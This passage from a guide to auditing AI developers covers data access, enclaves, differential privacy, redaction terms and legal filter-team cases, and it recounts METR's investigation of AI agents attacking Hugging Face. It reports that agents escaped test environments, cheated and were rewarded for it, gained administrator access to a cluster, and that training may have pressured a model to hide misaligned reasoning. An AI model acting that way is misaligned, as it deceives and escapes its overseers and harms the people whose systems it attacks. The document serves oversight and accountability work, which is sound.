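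METR requested classifiers over training data in a proposal for investigating AI misbehavior, which it published on July 28, 2026, soon after the Hugging Face incident. According to The Decoder, METR also wants outside investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts and interview staff. For even more thorough investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes.

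Training data here include books, web pages, and transcripts of the model attempting tasks, with successful attempts rewarded. If a model broke out of its test environment in 2,000 of those attempts and earned a reward each time, that would help explain why it later did something similar to another company. The transcripts may fill millions of pages and reveal how the developer designs its training tasks. A classifier that returns only counts would spare auditors the reading and keep those designs confidential.

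According to MINT Research, the terms METR agreed with OpenAI on July 29 excluded how the behavior arose during training from METR's investigation. OpenAI studied this itself and reported on August 26 that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to one of the models involved, and that the behavior was later reinforced. Outsiders had no way to check the finding. If OpenAI put the transcripts into an enclave and METR supplied the classifier, METR could confirm how the rate of cheating changed between training stages without removing any transcripts.

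A count would not show what caused the behavior. The model might have learned to cheat from those 2,000 attempts, or it might already have had the habit and shown it there. Retraining the model without those attempts would give better evidence, but the developer would have to pay for the computing and let outsiders influence an expensive experiment.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, has asked for broader access so that outsiders can examine the tasks, the rewards, partly trained versions of the model, and the developer's responses to warning signs. MINT Research reports that Apollo would protect the models' written reasoning by keeping the work on machines the developer controls and limiting how much data can leave them.

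### How much short answers reveal

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so an enclave that releases one answer a week reveals at most 52 bits a year. That is about six typed characters, too little to copy a conversation or a training set. Allowing a third answer, "unable to decide", raises the yearly limit to about 82 bits.

A limit on the number of answers protects a large collection well, but it protects a single secret poorly because a few bits are enough to pick one item out of a long list. Each well-chosen question halves the remaining possibilities, so 20 questions can distinguish 2^20, or 1,048,576, items. Suppose a developer has a million users, and an auditor knows that exactly one of them is a certain politician. The auditor could ask whether the politician is in the first half of the user list, then keep halving what remains. After 20 weeks the auditor would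 have the account number. The same method could uncover an exact figure in the training recipe, such as the number of medical articles it contains.

Counts can expose someone even faster. Suppose one program reports that 412 users mentioned depression in their family. A second program counts the same group, leaving out anyone who works at a particular school, and reports 411. If the man who took the heart medicine is the only employee of that school who uses the chatbot, someone can compare the two counts and tell that he mentioned it. Neither count looks dangerous by itself, and a rule against reporting groups smaller than 15 would allow both.

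#### Limiting what the answers give away

The first defense is to approve the questions as a set. Whoever reviews them should reject any question that singles out one person, or any count that covers almost the same people as an earlier count. If the developer has several auditors, it needs one list of everything they have asked, because one auditor could receive the count of 412 and another the count of 411.

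Rounding helps less than it seems to. Rounding to the nearest ten hides the difference between 412 and 411, which both become 410, but not the difference between 415 and 414, which become 420 and 410.

Adding random noise is more reliable. Under a method called differential privacy, the program adds a random number to each count so that any given result is almost as likely with one person's data as without it. A setting called epsilon (ε) limits the difference, so that neither probability can be more than e^ε times the other, or about 1.65 times if ε is 0.5. At that setting, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the man had mentioned depression could be at most 62% sure after seeing the noisy count.

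With the usual kind of noise at that setting, the reported count is within about six of the true count 95% of the time. An error of that size hardly matters if the true count is 412, but it matters a lot if the auditors want to know whether the chatbot gave dangerous advice to six people or to nobody.

Repeated questions weaken the protection because the epsilons add up. After ten such counts about the same people, the total is 5 and the factor is about 148, so the 50% suspicion could become 99% certainty. The parties therefore need to set a limit on the total in advance and stop when they reach it. The program should also count people rather than conversations. Otherwise, a man with 50 conversations could change the count by 50, and noise designed to hide a difference of one would not hide him.

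Noise of this kind protects people in the data but not facts about the data as a whole. If a developer wants to hide that a third of its training text is medical, a slightly noisy figure would still reveal it. The developer has to object to the question or agree to a vaguer one, such as whether the share is above 10%. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a related control for auditors who need to study a model's internal calculations. They would receive selected measurements through a standard interface, and controls on outgoing data would limit how much of the model anyone could reconstruct from them.

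The parties should also account for any other information that leaves the enclave. A public record that describes a successful appeal in a few words reveals much more than a yes-or-no answer. An observer could also infer something about what a program found from how long it ran, so releasing every answer at a fixed hour is safer.

### Flawed enclaves, misleading text and missing records

Attestation is only as reliable as the system around it. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, published in April 2026, describes how the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the enclaves that WhatsApp uses to summarize private messages with AI. The review found 28 issues, eight of them severe enough that an attacker might have bypassed the privacy protections. Before launch, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, fixed 16 completely and four partly, and chose to leave the other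 eight, which were minor.

Some of the problems arose because the enclave loaded information that the attestation did not cover. Another would have let an attacker who broke into one enclave reuse its attestation elsewhere. In these cases, users could have seen a valid attestation while someone read their messages. Trail of Bits blames how engineers built the system, not the idea of an enclave, and expects other projects to repeat the mistakes. Anyone who plans to audit medical conversations in an enclave should therefore pay for a security review of the enclave first.

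The machine's location also matters, because enclaves do not fully protect against skilled attackers with physical access to the hardware. The parties could put the machine in a data center that neither controls. They could also repeat the audit on chips from different manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result more trustworthy but the data less safe, because a single compromised enclave can leak the data. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for test questions that the evaluators can replace, but not for conversations about people's illnesses.

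Text in a conversation can also mislead the model that reads it. A developer can do this on purpose more easily if the model is openly available, because it can experiment on its own copy until it finds wording that works. Keeping the model secret prevents such experiments, but then the developer cannot tell whether the model's yes or no answers the agreed question. The parties could run five models from different companies and release only the majority answer. They could also finalize the set of records before the developer learns which models and instructions the auditors will use.

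Missing records are the hardest problem, because attestation shows which program ran but not whether the developer supplied every record. The program can check for missing records by looking for the 300 conversations that the auditors planted to test the labeling model. If the developer removed a random 1% of all conversations, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 would be missing. But if the developer removed only the six conversations with dangerous doses, the program would still find all 300 and would not detect the removal.

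Auditors could catch that kind of deletion if the developer gave them a hash of every conversation at the end of each day, before anyone knows which ones will matter. The enclave would later compare the records with the hashes and report how many records were missing. Some would be missing for good reasons, such as a user's request to delete an account, so the developer would have to explain each gap. The hashes would make it much harder to remove a March conversation in April, after a complaint about what the chatbot said, but they would not reveal a conversation that the developer left out of the daily hashes from the start.

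## Settle what may be withheld and what may be published

A program can detect that 40 conversations are missing from a developer's records, but a person must decide whether the developer had a good reason for withholding them. A developer may also let auditors read a record and then object to their publishing what it shows. American courts already have established tests for whether a document should stay hidden from an opponent. AI auditors and developers have argued more about what the auditors can tell the public.

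### How courts test a claim of protection

Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that withholds privileged documents must describe them to the other side, usually in a privilege log like the one that listed Okafor's e-mail. In an AI audit, "withholding log" is a better name, because many entries would concern trade secrets and private conversations rather than legal advice.

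Suppose the developer of the heart-medicine chatbot wants to withhold part of an engineer's timeline of the incident. The table shows a bad and a good way to log the withheld part.

| | Bad entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Incident document | No. 2417, timeline of the dosage incident, four pages |
| Date | 2026 | March 9, 2026 |
| Author and readers | Engineering | One named engineer; the head of safety and seven other named engineers |
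| Part withheld | All of it | 11 lines on page 2 |
| Protection claimed | Confidential and proprietary | Developer's trade secret |
| Reason | Disclosure would harm the company | The lines give the settings at which the safety filter blocks a reply, which a rival could copy |
| Part released | None | All dates, warnings and staff actions |
| Effect on the audit | Not stated | The lines do not show when staff learned of the danger |

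The bad entry gives the auditors nothing specific to dispute. With the good one, they can ask the filter team's engineer to confirm that the 11 lines contain only settings, and can see that only nine people had the document. The last row is the most useful and the easiest to abuse. The filter team should fill it in, because a developer who did so would be judging whether its own evidence matters.

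Logs take a lot of work. If the developer withholds 600 of its 6,000 incident records and each entry takes ten minutes, the log takes 100 hours. Since December 2025, the federal rules have required both sides to discuss early in a case how they will prepare these logs. An audit could use one entry for a routine category, such as account names, and separate entries for anything about the incident itself.

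A detailed entry can still be false, so someone has to read some of the withheld records. In the lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx, the drug company Merck claimed privilege over about 30,000 documents, and an appeals court suggested a careful review of about 2,000 representative ones. The referee in an audit could read a random 60 of the 600 withheld records. If nine of those were wrongly withheld, the total is probably between about 50 and 150, and the referee could make the developer review all 600 again.

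A random sample can miss the few records that matter most. If the 600 include the six conversations in which the chatbot recommended dangerous doses, there is about a 53% chance that none of the six is among the 60. The auditors should choose some entries themselves, such as everything dated within a week of March 3, when staff first flagged the problem.

If the two sides still disagree about a document, a judge can read it in private, which lawyers call *in camera* inspection. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the Supreme Court held that before a judge reads the documents, anyone who claims that a client used a lawyer to further a crime or fraud must offer enough evidence to support a reasonable belief that the documents may confirm the claim. An audit could set a lower threshold, since auditors often suspect a gap before they can prove anything about it.

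A party that doesn't support a privilege claim in time can lose the privilege. In 2005, the Ninth Circuit let stand a ruling that a railway company had waived privilege by producing its privilege log five months late. That penalty makes sense when the company that kept the bad log also owns the secret. But if a developer logs a private conversation badly, releasing it would punish the user who typed it. Releasing a lawyer's memo could also help the developer's opponents in court. An audit contract should therefore limit this penalty to the developer's own trade secrets. For other material, it should let the auditors report publicly that the developer didn't support its claim.

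### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI and outside auditors handled these questions without a court when the auditors investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the arrangement. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research started work at OpenAI's offices on the evening of July 29, the day the two sides agreed on terms. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

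The researchers agreed to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking contributed to their behavior. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates under investigation, June 26 to July 13. The two sides left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to prevent another one.

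The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they requested datasets and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, but OpenAI gave them transcripts that included the models' raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers saw no sign that this was untrue.

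The researchers found it harder to know whether they had the right transcripts. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the attack. METR also had a copy of the AI agents' message board, so the researchers drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Of the 15 messages about the attack, they could match only three to a transcript. OpenAI ran a larger check and concluded that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

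OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had, bringing their total to about 1,300. When they repeated the test, they could link 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the set. Other auditors can use this method whenever two sets of records should describe the same events. In the heart-medicine audit, the auditors could check whether every conversation that staff mention in an incident ticket also appears in the logs.

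#### What OpenAI let them publish

OpenAI was much stricter about the public report. It agreed at the start that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it kept the right to redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. The researchers paraphrased others and put them in curly brackets to distinguish them from quotations. They left out one passage because it was not among the thirty and they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

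METR first calculated that interruptions had erased 7.5% of certain agent activity from the records. It considers that figure too high and puts the loss at around 3% to 4%, but OpenAI redacted its reason for thinking so, and readers have to take the correction on trust.

OpenAI commented on drafts four times between August 2 and August 24. In response, the researchers made cuts and corrections and also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. OpenAI's review went further than a check for secrets, although METR stands by its conclusions.

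The report opens with a redaction statement, in which auditors tell readers whether anything removed mattered to the conclusions. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted "no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This wording still allows important cuts if the report describes them. For example, METR notes in one place that OpenAI removed some context about how it trained and used the main model. Readers of a redaction statement have to trust the auditor's overall judgment, whereas a withholding log would let them question each cut.

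The statement also doesn't cover topics that the researchers had agreed not to investigate. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that, by OpenAI's account, agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between July 13 and July 19. METR's investigation stopped at July 13, and OpenAI has published little about what happened next. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's own report, published the same day as METR's, omitted the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents.

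### Private reports, silent exits and vetoes

METR had more control over publication in an earlier project, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not make such an operation highly robust against efforts to stop it.

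METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, and no company had the right to approve it. The companies received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments.

However, the companies could withdraw silently at any time before they approved the use of their information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. The four that remained could redact or anonymize information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.

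#### Judging Anthropic's own redactions

METR has a different role when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports, because Anthropic writes the report and METR comments on it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it compared the full text with the version Anthropic planned to publish. Anthropic asked METR to assess the redactions on four criteria:

- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much;
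- whether its public reasons for the cuts were convincing;
- whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's;
- whether any cut was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified. They covered technical details such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters their data. The only redacted material that METR thought affected its assessment was some evidence about how much Anthropic's newer models differed from older ones. METR recommended that Anthropic summarize this evidence, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared.

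The most interesting problem came to light through follow-up questions, and comparing the two versions would not have revealed it. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pressured the model to hide misaligned reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR still cannot publish the document containing the original answer, so a redaction review needs follow-up questions as well as access to the full text.

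METR (2026) again read an unredacted report when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was very low, but considered several supporting claims weak.

Another Anthropic report, from February 2026, covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research. It contained no specific redactions for METR to judge because Anthropic had left much of its evidence out of the text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey, and that METR did not assess whether leaving this out was appropriate. Readers can't see where evidence has been left out, as they can with a blacked-out line, so an auditor's redaction statement should also cover evidence that a developer relies on but doesn't include.

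METR had access, but it still published its view in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk (METR, 2026).

The terms for publication improved during the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed sixteen days later. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk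 was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

| Work | What METR could read | Developer's control over the public text | What METR told readers about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Full and redacted reports, plus answers to questions | Review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | Its opinion of Anthropic's redactions, but not Anthropic's answers |
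| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Redaction of a company's own information and silent exit, but no approval of the report | Only the redactions it considered highly relevant |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | Redaction of non-public information, except the general scope and terms | The scope and terms, and whether any important cut went undescribed |
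| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and redaction | That Anthropic had both powers and used neither |
| Review of Anthropic's automated R&D section, November 2026 | A private risk report and extensive other data | Redaction of non-public information | All redactions important to its conclusions |

### The dispute over who controls the report

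Developers have serious reasons for wanting to check a report before the public sees it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details about computing power and training. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), the companies also worry that evaluators who work inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. They have discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone from working inside two companies at once. Theft is another concern. METR (2026) has disclosed two security incidents of its own, though it believes nobody accessed sensitive information.

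These reasons justify checking an auditor's report for secrets, but not controlling its conclusions. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But on October 13, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the talks. Another person told Reuters that outsiders may need some of what a company considers crucial intellectual property to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

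Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators and that OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

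Some critics think better publication terms would not be enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges believes that accountants with such ties would probably have to step aside. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), others have conditionally accepted embedded evaluators, including the supporters of a September letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

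METR says in the Hugging Face report that its relationships with developers influenced its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. It explains that its work depends on keeping those relationships good, and that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This is a reasonable tradeoff when access is voluntary, but it probably makes the published reports somewhat gentler than they would otherwise be, and readers cannot measure by how much.

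The dispute also depends on whether readers need the evidence or only the auditor's verdict. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity after the OpenAI investigation, Cotra (2026) argued that the evidence should be public. She points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A financial auditor can publish a short opinion because accountants broadly agree on what it means and what work it requires. An AI auditor who reports only that a risk is low asks readers to trust a judgment that other experts might not share. Cutting the excerpts from 100 to 30 therefore does more damage than it would in a field with established standards.

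### When a developer refuses access

Financial auditors respond to missing evidence according to how much it could affect the accounts. Suppose a company won't let them count the goods in one of its warehouses. They ask the managers to reconsider and then raise the refusal with the board. If the goods are worth enough to matter but the problem is limited to that warehouse, the auditors give a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts except for those goods. If the missing evidence could undermine the accounts as a whole, they decline to give an opinion or resign. They give an adverse opinion only when they have evidence that the accounts are seriously wrong.

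If someone deliberately destroys evidence, a judge can go further and let the jury assume that the evidence would have hurt that person's case. Brundage and colleagues propose an adverse inference for AI audits that is closer to this approach.

An AI auditor could use both responses. If the developer refuses to show any conversations from March, the auditor should at least decline to say whether staff reported the dangerous doses on time. It should assume that staff didn't report them on time only if the developer also rejects safer ways to answer the question. Privacy law may forbid the developer to hand over the conversations, but that doesn't explain why the developer would also refuse a doctor's labels or a count from a secure enclave. Neither response works if the contract lets the developer withdraw from the audit without disclosing it.

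Someone also has to decide whether a refusal or redaction is justified. In the 30-day audit, the referee, a retired judge, decides this. The referee could ask an independent engineer whether a technical detail would help a rival and whether a finding still makes sense without that detail. If the contract makes the referee an arbitrator, American courts will normally enforce the decision. Where the law requires an audit, a regulator or court could decide instead.

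Final-offer arbitration, which Major League Baseball uses to set some players' salaries, may suit disputes over wording. Each side proposes a version, and the referee must choose one without changing it. Both sides then have a reason to be moderate, because a developer that wants to black out a whole page would risk losing to an auditor who offers a careful two-line summary.

The 30-day protocol left publication to a separate annex, which could contain these rules:

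1. **Always public.** The audit team may publish its questions, the dates it covered, who paid, what access it had and which requests the developer refused.
2. **Grounds for cuts.** The developer may request a cut only to protect a trade secret, someone's private life, legal advice or information that would help people cause harm. It may correct facts, but it may not change conclusions or tone.
3. **Deadline.** The developer sends its requests by Day 29, with a log entry for each. The report comes out on time with disputed passages blacked out, and the referee chooses between the two sides' versions within two working days.
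4. **Early exit.** If either side ends the audit early, the audit team may publish that fact and the date.
5. **Full copy.** The referee keeps a sealed, unredacted copy for three years in case someone challenges a finding.
6. **Redaction statement.** The audit team states how many passages the developer removed, which conclusions they affected and what it did not examine. For example: "The developer removed 14 passages. Two affected our answer to Question 1, and we describe them on page 9. We did not examine events after June 30."

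## Guard the separation and repair a leak

Publication rules control what leaves an audit, but protected material can also reach the audit team during the work. Lawyers call the separation between the two teams a wall, and they call it contamination when protected material, or knowledge drawn from it, reaches people on the wrong side. Under the model protocol, anyone who sees something the filter should have removed stops reading and reports it the same day. This works only if the reader recognizes the mistake and is willing to admit it.

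### Three leaks in criminal cases

In 2016, FBI agents searched Eden Gardens, a Miami-area medical facility owned by Philip Esformes, whom prosecutors accused of defrauding public health programs of millions of dollars. Chief Judge Pryor (2023), in *United States v. Esformes*, recounts that the government knew a lawyer, Norman Ginsparg, had an office there, and that a member of the defense team warned the agents about privileged papers. The government used search agents from outside the investigation, who were supposed to set such papers aside. But nobody had properly told them how to recognize privileged papers, and they passed at least a hundred privileged documents to the prosecutors. Hogan Lovells adds that the agents had a box for possibly privileged papers, but no filter lawyer attended the search.

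The prosecutors started reading before anyone had confirmed that the papers were safe to read. More than four months after the search, one of them found a memo with a law firm's name at the top. She did not consult the defense or the court. Before the trial, the prosecutors also showed privileged documents to Ginsparg, hoping to persuade him to cooperate, and questioned his assistant about the same ones at length. The trial judge thought they were so focused on Ginsparg as a criminal that they forgot he was a lawyer. Auditors who suspect a company's lawyer of hiding an incident could make the same mistake.

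A magistrate judge found that the prosecutors had acted in bad faith and tried to obscure the record. The trial judge rejected that finding, but in 2018 he still called their work "often sloppy, careless, clumsy, ineffective". He barred the privileged evidence but let the same prosecutors continue. A jury convicted Esformes on 20 counts, and Pryor's court upheld the convictions. The government had called its own conduct "reckless" before that ruling, according to *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Martin, Watterson and colleagues, 2023), which Esformes's lawyers filed with the Supreme Court.

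The second case began in August 2022, when FBI agents searched Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's Florida home, for classified documents. A filter team screened what they took. In September, Judge Aileen Cannon noted at least two occasions on which investigators had come across material that the filter team later marked as potentially privileged. A filter lawyer told her the process was working, since the investigators had handed the material over, but Cannon doubted it. The investigators were right to hand it over, but the filter had already failed, and nobody could tell how many similar items they had read without realizing they might be privileged.

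The filter team's list of documents, which was meant to be secret, also reportedly ended up in the public court file by accident, according to Law&Crime's *Special Master Agrees to Send Cache of Mar-a-Lago Documents to DOJ* (2022). The list described a letter from Trump's doctor, papers on pardons and a document called "Message from Rudy". An audit's withholding log therefore needs protection too, because even a careful description can reveal that a record exists.

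In the third case, a grand jury indicted former FBI director James Comey in September 2025 on charges of lying to Congress and obstructing its work. Magistrate Judge William Fitzpatrick's opinion in *United States v. Comey* (2025) traces the leak of privileged material to files from Daniel Richman, a law professor who became one of Comey's lawyers in May 2017. FBI agents had obtained the files in 2019 and 2020 while investigating a leak to *The New York Times*. They let Richman and his university mark privileged messages but never asked Comey to do so, although he held the privilege in his exchanges with Richman. They closed that investigation in 2021 without charges and kept the files.

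On September 12, 2025, an agent searched copies of Richman's phone and tablet for conversations with Comey. The deadline for charging Comey was 18 days away. Nobody had sought a new warrant, and there was apparently no filter. A second agent noticed that some messages might be privileged. On September 25, that agent warned the lead agent and gave him a "limited overview" of the messages. Later that day, the lead agent was the only witness to testify to the grand jury. On October 13, the government asked the court to approve a filter team.

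Fitzpatrick saw no obviously privileged messages in what the grand jury received, but he was concerned that the overview might have shaped the testimony. Nobody could check that by looking for privileged pages. He found that Comey had a reasonable basis for challenging the government's conduct, but did not find that the government had broken the law. He ordered prosecutors to give the defense the grand jury record. CBS News reports that they replied that he might have misinterpreted some facts. The trial judge put the order on hold the same day, according to ABC News' *Judge in Comey case blocks order mandating DOJ hand over grand jury* (2025).

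No court decided whether the leak had damaged the case. Another judge dismissed the charges that month because the prosecutor who brought them, Lindsey Halligan, had not been lawfully appointed, according to Goudsward (2026), in *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases against Trump*. An appeals court heard the government's challenge in September 2026. Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments* reports that two of the three judges seemed to agree that the appointment meant the case could not proceed. The court does not appear to have ruled since.

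In all three cases, people on the investigators' side of the wall noticed the leak. The owners of the secrets could not have noticed it, because they did not know what the investigators were reading. The Comey leak started with old copies that the government no longer needed, which is a good reason to enforce the deadline for destroying an audit's files.

### Who has to prove what

Because investigators know what they have read and the owner of the documents usually has to guess, Green (1997), in *United States v. Neill*, made the government prove that its wall had held. In 1993, agents had seized about sixty boxes of material from Denis and James Neill's homes and their company. Two Justice Department lawyers formed a filter team and read most of the papers the Neills claimed were privileged.

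Green presumed that the prosecutors had learned what the filter team knew. The government could rebut this presumption by showing that it had suitable safeguards or that the Neills would suffer no harm. She put this burden on the government because it had chosen to have its own staff review the disputed papers when it could have sent them to a judge or special master.

The government met the burden. Its agents testified, and Green privately read two boxes of e-mails and other papers that documented the filter team's work. She was also impressed by how a tax agent on the case team handled a binder tab labeled as attorney-client material. He sealed that section without reading it, had a colleague witness this, and sent it to the filter team. Some weeks later he did much the same with an envelope. Two members of the case team also testified that they lacked computer skills, which helped to show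 that they had not opened the seized computers, though an AI audit team could hardly make the same argument.

In *Esformes*, Pryor's court required the defendant to prove "demonstrable prejudice", meaning actual harm to his defense, before it would dismiss the charges or remove the prosecutors. He could not, because the privileged papers had not led to any charges, appeared at the trial or given the government a strategic advantage. Esformes wanted the court to follow the Ninth Circuit, which makes the government prove that a leak was harmless if prosecutors deliberately breached the privilege and learned about the defendant's trial strategy. Pryor replied that Esformes had raised the argument too late and that his circuit's precedent ruled it out anyway.

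The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Green's presumption concerned whether information had crossed the wall. In *Esformes*, everyone agreed that it had, and the dispute was about whether this had harmed the defendant. Green also said that a court should not dismiss an indictment without substantial evidence of harm. But courts differ on who must prove harm, as the Ninth Circuit's rule shows.

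An audit contract should require the audit firm to show how far a secret spread, because the firm has its staff's notes, messages and access logs. It should require the developer to show the damage, because the developer knows what the secret is worth. Without the second requirement, a developer that disliked an audit could slip a secret into the released files and then claim that the whole team was contaminated.

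### What can replace a court's remedies

After a leak, courts most readily exclude the evidence. The judge in *Esformes* did so, and in a case about a general counsel's laptop, the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut partly granted a request to suppress two files even though the warrant had provided for a filter team. A court can also replace the exposed prosecutors or, as a last resort, dismiss the charges. Esformes's lawyers argued in their *Memo of Law in Support of Motion to Disqualify Prosecution Team* that courts had often replaced prosecutors, but they did not persuade the judge.

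Judges can also order the government to return the files. In December 2025, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled in *Richman v. United States* that the government had violated Richman's constitutional rights and ordered it to return his property. *Judge Orders Return Of Comey Atty Richman's Seized Files* (Foretek, 2025) reports that the government could leave one sealed copy with a Virginia court in case it later got a warrant. This preserved the evidence but took it away from the people who had misused it.

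Excluding evidence works in court because the main danger is that prosecutors will use it against its owner. Leaving a leaked training recipe out of an audit report does not stop the auditor from remembering it in a later job at a rival developer. Prosecutors also remember excluded evidence, but they seldom go to work for the defendant's competitor.

#### Later work and damages

The model protocol bars people who have read a trade secret from certain work for other AI developers for twelve months. That clause might be void in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because the state refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from practicing their profession. In 2008 the California Supreme Court struck down a similar contract term that barred a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen from working for certain clients for 18 months after leaving the firm.

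The auditor's promise to keep the secret still holds wherever they work next. California's courts are more lenient about agreements between businesses, so the audit firm could promise not to put an auditor who has seen the secret on a competitor's audit. A new employer could agree to keep the auditor off the relevant project for a year, as law firms do when they hire someone who used to represent the other side.

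Damages protect the developer less than they appear to. If a rival releases a similar model a year later, the developer will struggle to prove that the rival used the leaked method rather than developing it independently. The contract can set a sum in advance, but a court may refuse to enforce it if it is a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. A small nonprofit also could not pay much without insurance.

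#### Replacing the team or repeating the work

Replacing the whole audit team is the most thorough remedy, but qualified people are scarce. METR's *Updates* show how small the field is. METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report on October 20, 2026, the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring on October 22, and another review on November 5. One METR employee carried out the OpenAI test with someone from Redwood Research. METR may well have used different people for each company. But if a leak disqualified everyone at METR from working on one of them, that developer would have few other auditors to choose from.

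Replacing the exposed auditor and redoing the affected finding is usually enough. The new auditor gets the original question and the properly released records, but not the leaked record or the first auditor's notes. If the new auditor reaches the same conclusion, the finding no longer depends on the leak. If not, the auditors should withdraw the finding or look for other support, such as a count from a secure enclave.

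Audits have no good equivalent to dismissing a case. Canceling the audit would reward a developer whose own lawyers had released the wrong file. A leaked record might also show that the chatbot is still recommending dangerous doses, and the auditors can't ignore that just because they saw it by mistake. The contract should let them tell the referee, who can require the developer to deal with the danger without making the record public.

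### How METR separates its data

METR holds secrets from several competing developers, so it needs walls inside its own organization. METR (2026) sorts its data into four categories, in what it describes as a simplified list:

| Category | Data | Access keys |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Results and transcripts that anyone can read | None listed |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results and outputs from public models | Keys to public models |
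| Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or any that include a model's hidden reasoning | Keys to private models, hidden reasoning or models without their usual safeguards |
| Highly sensitive information | Model designs, training processes, release dates and internal incidents | None listed |

METR keeps the last two categories behind information barriers, so only people who need access have it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (February 2026) describes the day-to-day rules. It uses six levels of confidentiality instead of four because it also covers matters like funding and METR's relationships with developers. Staff put the level at the start of document and channel names so that nobody has to remember it.

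When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR invents an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use it even when both people in a conversation know which model they mean. Only the researchers working on that evaluation can see the model's answers, and they work on a separate, secret copy of METR's code. New staff practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

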